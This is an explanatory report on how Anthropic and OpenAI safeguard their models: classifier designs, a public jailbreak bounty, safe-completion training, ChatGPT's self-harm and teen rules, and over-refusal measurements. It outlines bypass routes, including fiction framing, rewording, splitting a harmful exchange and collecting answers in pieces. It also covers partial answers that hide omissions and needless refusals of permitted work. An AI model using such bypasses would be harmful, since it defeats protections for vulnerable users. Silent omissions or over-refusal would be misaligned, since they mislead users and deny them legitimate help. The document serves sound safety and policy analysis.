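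Most of the other changes gave the classifiers better examples of what to allow. The researchers greatly expanded the list of harmless subjects, used more training data and rewrote the examples in more ways. In a separate experiment, adding examples generated from the harmless list improved detection of jailbreaks by over 40%. Harmless examples help catch attacks because the researchers chose thresholds that caught as many jailbreaks as possible within a fixed limit on false positives. A classifier that mistakes fewer harmless prompts for harmful ones can use a stricter threshold and stay within that limit.

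More data didn't always help. For the chemical-weapons version, the researchers left out examples from an automated attacker because its supposedly harmless prompts were too similar to the forbidden subjects, which made the two harder to tell apart. In early experiments, they got better results by adding the subjects a classifier wrongly refused to the harmless list and retraining it. This could restore answers to harmless users without the company permitting anything new.

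The classifiers needed less computation because they became smaller. In a sample of real traffic, prompts averaged about 19,300 tokens and answers about 600, so most of the classifiers' computation went to processing prompts. The prototype's classifiers were as large as the model they protected, and probably nearly doubled the computation needed for an answer. The improved version's classifiers used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

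### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic opened a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, one level at a time. Two days into the challenge, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

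Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of effort. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have patched them in normal operation. Even so, the result showed that the improved classifiers could be broken.

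### Everyday use and the successor

The classifiers went into regular use in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic planned to patch newly discovered jailbreaks by generating similar ones and training a new classifier on them, and it accepted that its safeguards might occasionally block legitimate questions. In its report on these protections, Anthropic mentioned exemptions for trusted users, which could keep some specialists from being wrongly blocked. It also accepted weaker protection against weapons methods it had not focused on, so the narrow rules that spared most users also reduced safety.

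In a statement quoted by CyberScoop, Anthropic said that by September it had cut false positives to a tenth of the level it first described and half the level at Opus 4's launch. Users who hit a block on the new Claude Sonnet 4.5 could continue the conversation with the older Sonnet 4.

Further testing had meanwhile shown that an attacker could make the prompt and the answer each look harmless by itself, which was a weakness because one classifier read the prompt and the other read the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, describes how Anthropic replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. This made the system harder to jailbreak but increased the compute needed for the safeguards by half.

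To reduce computation, the researchers added a simpler check that runs before the main one. Their final version uses a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that Claude computes internally while it writes. Claude computes these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no work. It checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45, and blocks the exchange if the result is too high.

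This design protects harmless users from the probe's mistakes. Out of 100,000 queries, the probe would send about 5,500 for a second check, and the system would block about 50. The other 5,450 would get answers as usual. In training, the researchers also averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one alarming word could not trigger it.

| System | Cost of safeguards, first generation = 100 | Serious vulnerabilities per million attack attempts | Production queries refused |
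|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system without a probe | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final safeguards need about one twenty-eighth of the computation of the rebuilt first generation. This is consistent with Anthropic's report that the added computation fell from 23.7% to roughly 1%.

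The gain in robustness over the two-stage system is much less certain. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious vulnerability, which was not a universal jailbreak. If the final system had been as vulnerable as the two-stage one, there would still have been about a 50% chance of them finding at most one serious vulnerability. Paid testers didn't find a fully universal jailbreak for the two-stage system either, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

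Anthropic describes the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is a rise in refusals across conversations, each of which may contain many queries, and it covers only chemical weapons, while the 0.05% is the share of individual queries refused. The drop is about a third when compared with the rebuilt first generation, which refused 0.073% of queries. Both intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final one. The systems also protected different models at different times, so even these comparisons are rough.

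Anthropic has since added a check that runs after Claude has replied. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude rates the safety of each conversation, partly to help decide which ones people should review. At a false positive rate of 1%, it flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful. A filter that blocked harmless queries at that rate would refuse 20 times as many as the 2026 classifiers do, but a false alarm here withholds nothing at the time because the user already has the answer. The results have also helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers.

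### What a rate of 0.05% means

The 0.05% figure comes from a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026. The classifiers ran alongside the model without affecting its replies. The figure includes any queries that the system was right to flag, so the share of ordinary traffic flagged by mistake was probably lower. It excludes Claude's own refusals.

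A general user who sends 20 queries a day sends 7,300 a year, so a block rate of 0.05% would mean three or four blocks a year. Most people would see fewer, and the classifiers would barely make the tool less useful to them, because they never ask about anything close to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

As with Fable 5's launch safeguards, a low average can hide a much higher rate for specialists. If a share s of all queries lies near the boundary, the average block rate is

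s × (rate near the boundary) + (1 − s) × (rate elsewhere).

The table assumes that the system only blocks questions near the boundary. It gives the block rate near the boundary that would produce an overall average of 0.05%, and what that rate would mean for a specialist who asks only such questions. The last column also assumes that blocks are independent.

| Share of all queries near the boundary | Block rate near the boundary | Blocks in a day of 20 questions | Chance of finishing a ten-question job without a block |
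|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 1 | 60% |
| 1 in 400 | 20% | 4 | 11% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 10 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 100% | 20 | 0% |

The average of 0.05% is compatible with every row. Narrowing this down would require rates for specialist questions, which Anthropic hasn't published for the successor. It did publish them for the chemical-weapons classifiers of 2025, which wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level test. Those classifiers also raised the refusal rate for everyday conversations about chemistry by 3.4 percentage points, about nine times the increase across all traffic.

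At the GPQA rate, a chemist who asked 20 such questions a day would have about five blocked, and would complete a ten-question task without a block only about 5% of the time. The researchers attribute these errors to the classifiers' limited ability to process difficult chemistry. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of them while catching the same share of attacks, so much of this loss may be avoidable.

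The successor may not have recovered it. When the researchers set the probe and the separate classifiers to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats, the probe flagged more harmless science questions than the classifiers did. The second check should correct many of these errors, but the experiment shows that safeguards with the same refusal rate on ordinary chats can differ in how often they flag scientists' harmless questions.

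### Tests by outside researchers

Independent tests of later Claude models have found very high refusal rates near the boundary between harmless and dangerous requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 requests to design or analyse proteins. The requests came in sets of three with the same task but different targets, from an ordinary human protein to a toxin or a protein from a dangerous pathogen. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, and the odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher through Anthropic's service than through others.

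The researchers also calculated Youden's J, which here is the share of risky requests refused minus the share of harmless ones refused. J was 65% lower for Claude Opus 4.7 than for earlier versions. On this test, Opus 4.7 refused more harmless requests and was no better at detecting risky ones. The test doesn't prove that Constitutional Classifiers were responsible, because outsiders can't see which safeguard produced a refusal. But almost all of Anthropic's refusals carried the same reason code, which fits a separate filter better than case-by-case decisions by the model.

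*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 61 longer tasks adapted from published biology. The systems refused between 7% and 74% of them, depending on the model and the software around it. Claude Opus models refused the most, and most refusals across the test came from the companies' filters before the model could examine the data. Most systems refused these tasks more often than tasks with a real hazard hidden in an attached file. The researchers work for biotechnology companies, which have an interest in easier access. They deliberately chose borderline tasks and don't consider every refusal a mistake.

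Both results are consistent with the 0.05% average, since very few of Claude's users design proteins. They also don't show that strict protection must spread to the rest of biology. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of 52 models, found that a model can refuse more high-risk questions without refusing more ordinary ones.

How many questions a model refuses depends partly on how broadly its developer writes the rules. Anthropic wrote much broader rules for the biology classifiers it launched with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that the model then refused some anatomy and physiology questions from medical students' exams.

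## GPT-5 and partial answers in place of refusals

A classifier can only block an answer or let it through, and OpenAI used to train its models to make much the same choice. They were supposed to refuse requests that broke the rules and answer all others in full. OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to give part of an answer and leave out details that could help someone do harm. The company calls this approach safe completions.

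### Why yes-or-no refusals reward rewording

A model that must either answer or refuse has to guess what the user intends, often from the wording alone. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with a dual-use question about the electrical equipment needed to set off a firework from a distance. They asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model, for the same information in two ways. The model supplied all the figures when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused in one sentence when the wording was blunter about what the user wanted to do.

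An attacker who is refused can therefore get a full answer by rewording the question, while an honest person who happens to ask bluntly gets no answer unless they reword it too. Making the model stricter or looser doesn't solve this, because a stricter model refuses both wordings and a looser one answers both.

### How the training works

OpenAI first changed the test in its rules on illicit behaviour from whether the user seemed to want advice or instructions for wrongdoing to whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. GPT-5 may give a broad overview of how thieves steal cars, for example, but not instructions that a thief could follow.

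The training has two stages. In the first, a model receives each request together with the rules and gives one of three kinds of reply. It answers harmless requests in full. For restricted subjects, it gives general guidance without usable details. If it can't safely answer any part of the request, it refuses, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives. The researchers remove unsafe examples and train the new model on the rest without showing it the rules, so it has to learn to apply them from memory.

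In the second stage, the model writes replies and two other models score them. The safety score s is 1 for a reply that keeps to the rules, 0 for a serious violation, and something in between for a minor one. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1. A reply can earn a high h by doing what the user asked, or by offering relevant alternatives and a well-explained refusal. The reward is

r = h × s.

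GPT-5's reply to the fireworks question is an example of the partial answers this training favours. It withheld the figures but pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered to write a circuit template with symbols in place of numbers. The scores in this table are invented.

| Reply to the fireworks question | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
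| General: which standards apply and whom to consult | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Intermediate: a circuit template with symbols only | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Full detail: currents, battery type and wire lengths | 1 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI multiplies the safety and helpfulness scores, so a seriously unsafe answer earns nothing, and neither does a flat refusal. The model earns the most by helping as far as the rules allow. If OpenAI added the scores instead, the full, unsafe answer would still earn half the maximum reward for being helpful.

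The limit is less strict for minor violations. If the full answer scored 0.7 for safety, its reward would be 0.7, which is higher than the template's. In practice, the limit is therefore stricter if the scoring model gives borderline answers low safety scores.

If a user says they want to hurt someone, GPT-5 is still supposed to refuse even general information that it would give to anyone else. That user can start again without the threat, but then gets only what the rules allow everyone.

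### What OpenAI's experiments found

Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons. They first trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one to refuse and one to give safe completions, but otherwise the same way. They then compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. The second pair is closer to what users had, but GPT-5 differed from o3 in many ways besides its use of safe completions.

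The researchers used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, two-thirds of them about illicit activity, and collected four replies per prompt from each model. Another model classified each prompt as harmless, dual use or malicious, and graded the replies as safe or unsafe. It also scored the safe replies for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

In the controlled comparison, safe completions made replies to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on harmless and malicious ones. Helpfulness rose slightly on harmless and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer and more helpful than o3 on all three kinds of prompt. It was safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

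The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts is weak evidence about how harmless users fared. It came from replacing flat refusals, which score 1, with safety advice and alternatives. Some of the users who sent these prompts may have been harmless, since the grading model tended to class ambiguous prompts as malicious, but most of them still didn't get what they had asked for.

The remaining unsafe answers also became less dangerous. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. In the controlled comparison, safety got slightly worse in one category, malicious prompts about illicit activity. The researchers think the extra failures were mostly mild, as might happen with a reward that tolerates minor violations.

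For 2,000 of the prompts, all about illicit behaviour, people also compared the models' replies. They didn't see OpenAI's rules or know which model wrote each reply.

| Model | Replies that reviewers considered safe | Comparisons in which reviewers found it more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusals | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

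Safe-completion training removed much of the advantage of wording a request innocently, but it did less against jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) attributes to this training significant gains over the older GPT-4o on illicit requests for the faster version of GPT-5, which doesn't reason before answering. But when testers added known jailbreaks to prompts about non-violent crime, that version gave unsafe answers 6.6% of the time, compared with 6.3% for GPT-4o.

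### How the scores can hide a loss

Yuan and colleagues average helpfulness only over safe answers, to keep it separate from safety. Suppose ten people with harmless intentions ask the fireworks question. The old model gives eight of them the full figures, which the grader marks as unsafe, and refuses the other two. Its reported helpfulness is 1, because only the two refusals count and each scores 1. The new model gives all ten a partial answer that scores 3. Reported helpfulness has tripled, but if the full answers had counted, at 4 each, the average would have fallen from 3.4 to 3.

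The human reviewers' comparisons avoid this problem because they included unsafe answers. But the reviewers weren't planning a fireworks display themselves, so they didn't need any figure that an answer left out.

The helpfulness scale also gives vague answers high scores. A reply that answers only part of the question gets 3 out of 4, as does one that only offers useful alternatives. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) puts these two kinds of reply in separate categories, and OR-Bench counts a reply that only offers alternatives as a refusal. GPT-5's reply about fireworks could therefore score 3 out of 4 on the helpfulness scale and count as a refusal on OR-Bench.

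*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) measured the gap between not refusing and being useful. After one kind of training, Llama 2, an old Meta model, needlessly refused 19.5% of 200 test prompts. It gave useful replies to 68.5%, meaning they scored at least 4 out of 5 for both helpfulness and correctness. The other 12% of replies were neither refusals nor useful. A second training method cut refusals by five percentage points and raised useful replies by four. These scores also came from a model, GPT-5.1.

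### Omissions that users can't see

GPT-5's reply about fireworks listed what it was withholding, so the user knew to look elsewhere. OpenAI's training doesn't clearly require this for every partial answer. A refusal is the only one of the three kinds of reply that has to include a reason. A partial answer should give general guidance within the safety limits, but its description doesn't include telling the user that anything is missing.

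If the security engineer asks whether an attacker could exploit their code, and the model finds a specific flaw but gives only a sensible overview of common ones, the engineer may conclude that the code is sound. A flat refusal would be more annoying but less misleading. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that avoids this false reassurance by keeping the refusal explicit and adding an explanation and constructive alternatives.

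Hidden omissions also make the loss harder to measure. Users have no refusal to complain about, and satisfaction ratings are a poor substitute for complaints because participants in a study by Nahar and colleagues preferred even false answers to refusals.

### Who gains and who loses

Using safe completions to stop people from rewording their way past refusals also gives some harmless users less useful answers. Those who would have been refused now get a partial answer, but so do those whose wording would have got them a full one. If a partial answer is worth a fraction v of a full one, and the old model fully answered a share q of harmless requests and refused the rest, harmless users gain on average only if v is greater than q. For example, if a partial answer is worth 40% of a full one, they gain on average only if the old model refused more than 60% of harmless requests.

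The value of a partial answer depends on what the user needs. A student who wants to know how an electric igniter works loses almost nothing without the figures. A technician who needs the right current for tonight's fireworks display gets very little from a template and has to find the manufacturer's data sheet, which is slower but probably safer than trusting a chatbot. The people who lose most used to be those who worded their questions badly, but under the new training they are those who need exact details, and rewording is much less likely to help them.

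The evidence favours safe completions for clearly harmless requests, where the controlled comparison found a small gain in helpfulness. The helpfulness average leaves out unsafe answers, but these should be rare for such requests, so the omission can't have distorted it much. For dual-use requests, the published scores can't show whether harmless users gained or lost overall.

The reward also scores each reply separately, so it isn't designed to stop attackers who piece together a forbidden answer from several replies, as Glukhov and colleagues did.

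### Later OpenAI models

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes the safety approach as largely unchanged. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the "safe completion rate" as its main measure in tests with difficult prompts. Despite its name, this rate measures only whether the model's replies and actions stay within the rules, so a flat refusal would pass. OpenAI measured helpfulness on legitimate requests separately and reports that Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures. Astra was also less likely to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental warnings.

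OpenAI has returned to judging users as well as answers. Astra refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. OpenAI also combines warning signs from several conversations, which makes it harder to collect an answer in pieces. This safeguard is harder to get around because rewording a prompt doesn't change an account's history. But a security engineer whose account OpenAI has wrongly flagged can't fix the problem by asking a clearer question.

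OpenAI has also returned to stricter safeguards around the model. It reports that those for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than earlier ones. It acknowledged that they could hinder harmless users, and let people retry blocked prompts on a weaker model.

GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, needed another correction. OpenAI adjusted the model's refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after finding that it had become easier to jailbreak (Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a related problem: an early version, tested without its outer biology classifiers, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the test. Versions with the full safeguards had refused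 them all along, so the weakness was in the model's own training. OpenAI still relies on outright refusal for requests this dangerous.

Independent testing still barely covers the requests for which partial answers matter most. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that gives models higher scores for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The first version deliberately covers only harms with no legitimate use and leaves more ambiguous ones for later.

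## Fiction and the self-harm rules in ChatGPT

Partial answers work well when the danger lies in a few technical details, such as the current needed to light a firework. Fiction about suicide is harder for a chatbot because the person at risk may be the user. A novelist may ask how a suicidal character would think and talk, and someone in crisis may send an identical prompt with themselves as the character. A user can also be both, since people write stories about their own despair.

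Checking who is asking helps less with questions about self-harm than with questions about viruses, because a developer can confirm that a user is a biologist or an adult, but no document proves that someone isn't in crisis. Refusing everyone isn't clearly safe either. Tang and colleagues surveyed chatbot users and mental health professionals, who found refusals neither clearly harmful nor clearly helpful.

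Most scenes about suicide need feelings, dialogue and the effect on a family, and very few need a method that would work. ChatGPT can therefore still help novelists with most of these scenes if it withholds only usable details, but not if it refuses the whole subject. OpenAI has used both kinds of restriction since 2025.

### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. As Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they brought claims for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence.

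The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) dates Adam's first use of ChatGPT to September 2024. His parents allege that he got past its safeguards by presenting questions as fiction, and that ChatGPT had told him it could discuss the subject for a piece of writing. If so, he didn't have to find the workaround himself. Fortune (2025) reports that they also allege OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but never ended them.

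On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including how it blocks content. The company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, though this admission was not specifically about Adam's chats.

Responding to the suit in court in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It argued that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also said he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. It blamed his "misuse" of the product, as Lawler reported in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*. OpenAI's terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent, and prohibited using ChatGPT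 for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards.

The terms of use may affect who is legally liable, but they don't stop the model from giving an answer. They are also a weaker defence if the chatbot did suggest the fictional framing, which a court would have to establish. The 100 referrals don't contradict the parents' account, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one reply and still answer the next question if the user says it's for a novel. Even if a safeguard failed, that wouldn't prove that the chatbot caused the death.

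The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), issued in February, joined the case with 11 others against OpenAI. OpenAI supported joining the cases, and Matthew Raine opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases until a new judge took charge. By August that judge had approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). No court had decided by then whether the allegations were true.

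### Stricter rules for everyone

In September 2025, OpenAI started routing sensitive conversations to a slower, more careful model that reasons before it answers, even if the user had chosen a different one. OpenAI also introduced parental controls that month.

Some paying users complained that the routing replaced the model they had picked, even in conversations they considered harmless. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the switch applied to individual messages and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Routing disrupts a novelist's work less than a refusal does, but a novelist who chose a model for its style could lose that style in the most emotional scenes, which are most likely to trigger the switch.

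In October, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had about 800 million weekly users, so that is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI also reported that an updated GPT-5 followed the company's rules in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. That score doesn't measure how often the model turned away people who were writing stories.

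The 0.15% estimate supports both sides of the argument. For every user who shows such signs, a restriction on all users applies to more than 600 who don't, although most of them never raise the subject. But 1.2 million people a week is a very large number to protect with a safeguard that fails when someone mentions a story.

### Altman's two statements

In a September 2025 statement, Altman proposed different rules for adults and teenagers. By default, ChatGPT should not give anyone instructions for suicide, but it should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide. With teenagers, it should not discuss suicide or self-harm, even for creative writing, or engage in flirtatious conversation.

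Under this plan, an adult novelist could still write nearly any scene, leaving out only some details. The whole subject would be off limits to teenagers, so a 16-year-old who wanted help with a story about a friend's death would get none, at least under the rule as Altman described it. The justification is that a chatbot can't tell this teenager from one who is using the story to ask about themselves, and a mistake could be fatal.

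In October, Altman conceded that restrictions introduced because of mental health concerns had made ChatGPT less useful or enjoyable for many users who had no mental health problems. This is unusually direct support for the claim that safeguards reduce usefulness, because it came from the head of the company that had imposed them. But he was announcing that OpenAI would relax the restrictions, so he had a reason to emphasise what users would regain. He gave no figures, and he didn't distinguish writers who had lost help with a scene from people who missed a warmer conversational style.

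Altman also promised that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December 2025. The launch slipped into 2026, and that March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. Erotica would mostly have been a new permission, so a patch didn't take it away. But the plan, like the rules on fiction about suicide, needed a reliable way to tell adults from teenagers.

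### Age prediction as a patch

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would use a model to predict which users were under 18 and apply stricter rules to them. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the model uses the age of the account, when the person is active, patterns of use, conversation topics and the user's stated age. If the prediction is uncertain, OpenAI's policy is to apply the stricter rules.

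Age prediction, like the account checks OpenAI uses for cybersecurity requests, is hard to get around by rewording a prompt. It also lets adults keep the help with fiction that OpenAI withholds from teenagers.

It mainly disadvantages adults whom the model misclassifies as teenagers. They can soon restore their access by confirming their age through Persona, an outside verification company, usually with a selfie or an identity document. Adults who are unwilling to do this don't regain access until the prediction changes.

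OpenAI hasn't published a rate for either kind of error, so outsiders can't calculate how many people are affected. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the system had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults. The number of adults classed as minors depends on the threshold OpenAI chooses. This table uses 1,000 hypothetical accounts, 900 belonging to adults and 100 to teenagers. Its error rates are invented, except for the 12%.

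| Threshold | Teenagers treated as adults | Adults treated as teenagers | Share of accounts under teenage rules that belong to adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: misses 12% of teenagers, misjudges 2% of adults | 12 | 18 | 17% |
| Strict: misses 4% of teenagers, misjudges 10% of adults | 4 | 90 | 48% |

The stricter setting protects eight more teenagers and restricts 72 more adults, or nine adults for each teenager. Many people would accept that tradeoff if the adults only had to take a selfie to verify their age, but it is harder to accept if they refuse and permanently lose the functions.

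The AI Downside's *‘I’ll Simply Cancel’* (2026) collected complaints from Hacker News in September 2026, after Anthropic had stopped serving minors. Several users wrote that they would cancel rather than prove who they were. Most of this anger was about Claude, though, and people who threaten to cancel don't always do it.

Age prediction also reduces the privacy of users it classifies correctly, because OpenAI has to analyse everyone's behaviour to find the teenagers. The company presented this as a conflict between safety and privacy. Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* only partly accepts that framing, and warns that child safety has served before as a pretext for weakening privacy protections.

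Teenagers would lose far more if ChatGPT excluded minors altogether than if it only refused to help them with certain stories. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week, though the company has a commercial interest in keeping them as users.

A more basic weakness is that adults also go through crises. Zane Shamblin, whose parents brought one of the suits joined with the Raines', was 23 when he died. Even a perfect age predictor would have applied the adult rules to him. Fiction did not play the role in his case that the Raines allege it played in theirs, but his case shows that age is a poor substitute for knowing whether someone is in danger. For adults, OpenAI still depends on the model to detect distress behind a story.

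### Tests of the protections for teenagers

OpenAI's rules for teenagers now restrict much more than stories about self-harm. In December 2025, OpenAI published new model guidelines for users under 18 alongside GPT-5.2, as Curry reported in *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* (2025). Under the current version, the model should not take part in first-person sexual or violent role-play with teenagers, even if it isn't graphic. Read literally, this rule also covers a sword fight in a fantasy adventure. In August 2026, the company combined its teenage safeguards and some study features under the name ChatGPT for Teens.

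The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the family media nonprofit Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT before and after that launch. Its testers sent more than 4,000 prompts and repeated the same ones on the same kinds of accounts, so the comparison should mostly reflect the new mode. They rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, so OpenAI had blocked at least one fictional workaround fairly well. ChatGPT was worse at recognising distress. After the launch, it failed to refer the user to crisis support in more than a quarter of the mental health conversations that called for it. The testers also explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent received an alert. Parents received alerts only for accounts that already had weeks of sensitive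 conversations.

The testers registered some accounts as adults and used them over many days. Age prediction didn't switch any of them to the teenage rules, even when a tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. A real teenager's account might give the model more evidence of age, such as homework questions and activity after school, so the test doesn't show how often age prediction fails. But it suggests that a teenager who enters a false birth date may keep the adult rules for some time, including the more permissive ones on fiction.

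OpenAI disputed the findings and argued that the testing didn't reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). The institute that ran the test takes some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates, though it keeps control of its results. The test didn't measure how many harmless stories the teenage rules block, so it covers only one side of the trade-off. Weak protection doesn't mean that the rules block few of these stories, because a mode can fail to detect one teenager's despair and still refuse to write another's fantasy battle.

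### Limits that ignore the reason for asking

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced restrictions on violent subjects that go further than its rules on suicide, because some of them apply, in OpenAI's words, "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks and the people who carried them out. It won't reconstruct an attack or explain which weapons the attacker used and how they got them.

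This means calling the request a novel no longer gets a user those details. A novelist basing a book on a real attack can't get them by explaining the project or proving their age, but can still ask about warning signs and the effects on victims and communities. The limits apply even to details available elsewhere online, so the novelist mostly loses time, and someone planning violence can still look them up.

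Teenagers face a broader restriction, as ChatGPT will stop giving them practical information about weapons and security systems even if the question looks harmless and the account shows no sign of violent intent. Marteklas, writing in the Polish magazine CHIP, thought new limits were needed but suspected that OpenAI mainly wanted to protect itself legally (*OpenAI dba o bezpieczeństwo czy po prostu umywa ręce*, 2026). OpenAI had reason to worry about lawsuits, since eight state attorneys general had filed new suits against it two weeks before the announcement, as Bernard and Hendrix reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

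OpenAI will also let ChatGPT end a conversation if the user seems fixated on violence, and may pause an account after this happens several times. A crime writer who spends months on the same killer could seem similarly fixated. Rewording the scene after each block might put the account at further risk, because under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, people who circumvent its safeguards may lose access. The company plans to publish its first report on violence prevention in early 2027. Outsiders won't be able to tell how often ChatGPT mistook novelists for threats unless that report counts the conversations it ended by mistake.

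## Claude Fable 5: one bypass, its patch and the cost to programmers

Nobody has measured how much OpenAI's limits on violent subjects hinder novelists. There is much better evidence on the effects of a patch that Anthropic made to Claude Fable 5. The company released the model on 9 June 2026, withdrew it three days later after a government order, and brought it back on 1 July with a new classifier. The underlying model was the same, so testers could run the same tasks on both versions and attribute most of the difference to the patch.

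### The safeguards at launch

Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted cyber defenders and offered the same model to everyone as Fable 5. Fable 5 had classifiers that passed flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions never used this fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.

People who ran long automated jobs could miss the switch. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, it could happen mid-task in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which recorded it in a separate log entry and not in the answer.

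After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published the four categories of use that its cybersecurity classifiers try to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
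| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools also find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, repairing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow |

Even the prohibited category includes some things defenders do regularly, such as testing whether a program can avoid detection by security software. Anthropic blocks these because attackers gain far more from them than defenders do.

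The safety margin covers much of the low-risk category and part of the benign one. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so the classifiers can block a programmer with an ordinary bug because the code handles passwords. The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, because someone who gets only slightly past the classifiers gets answers to requests that were probably harmless.

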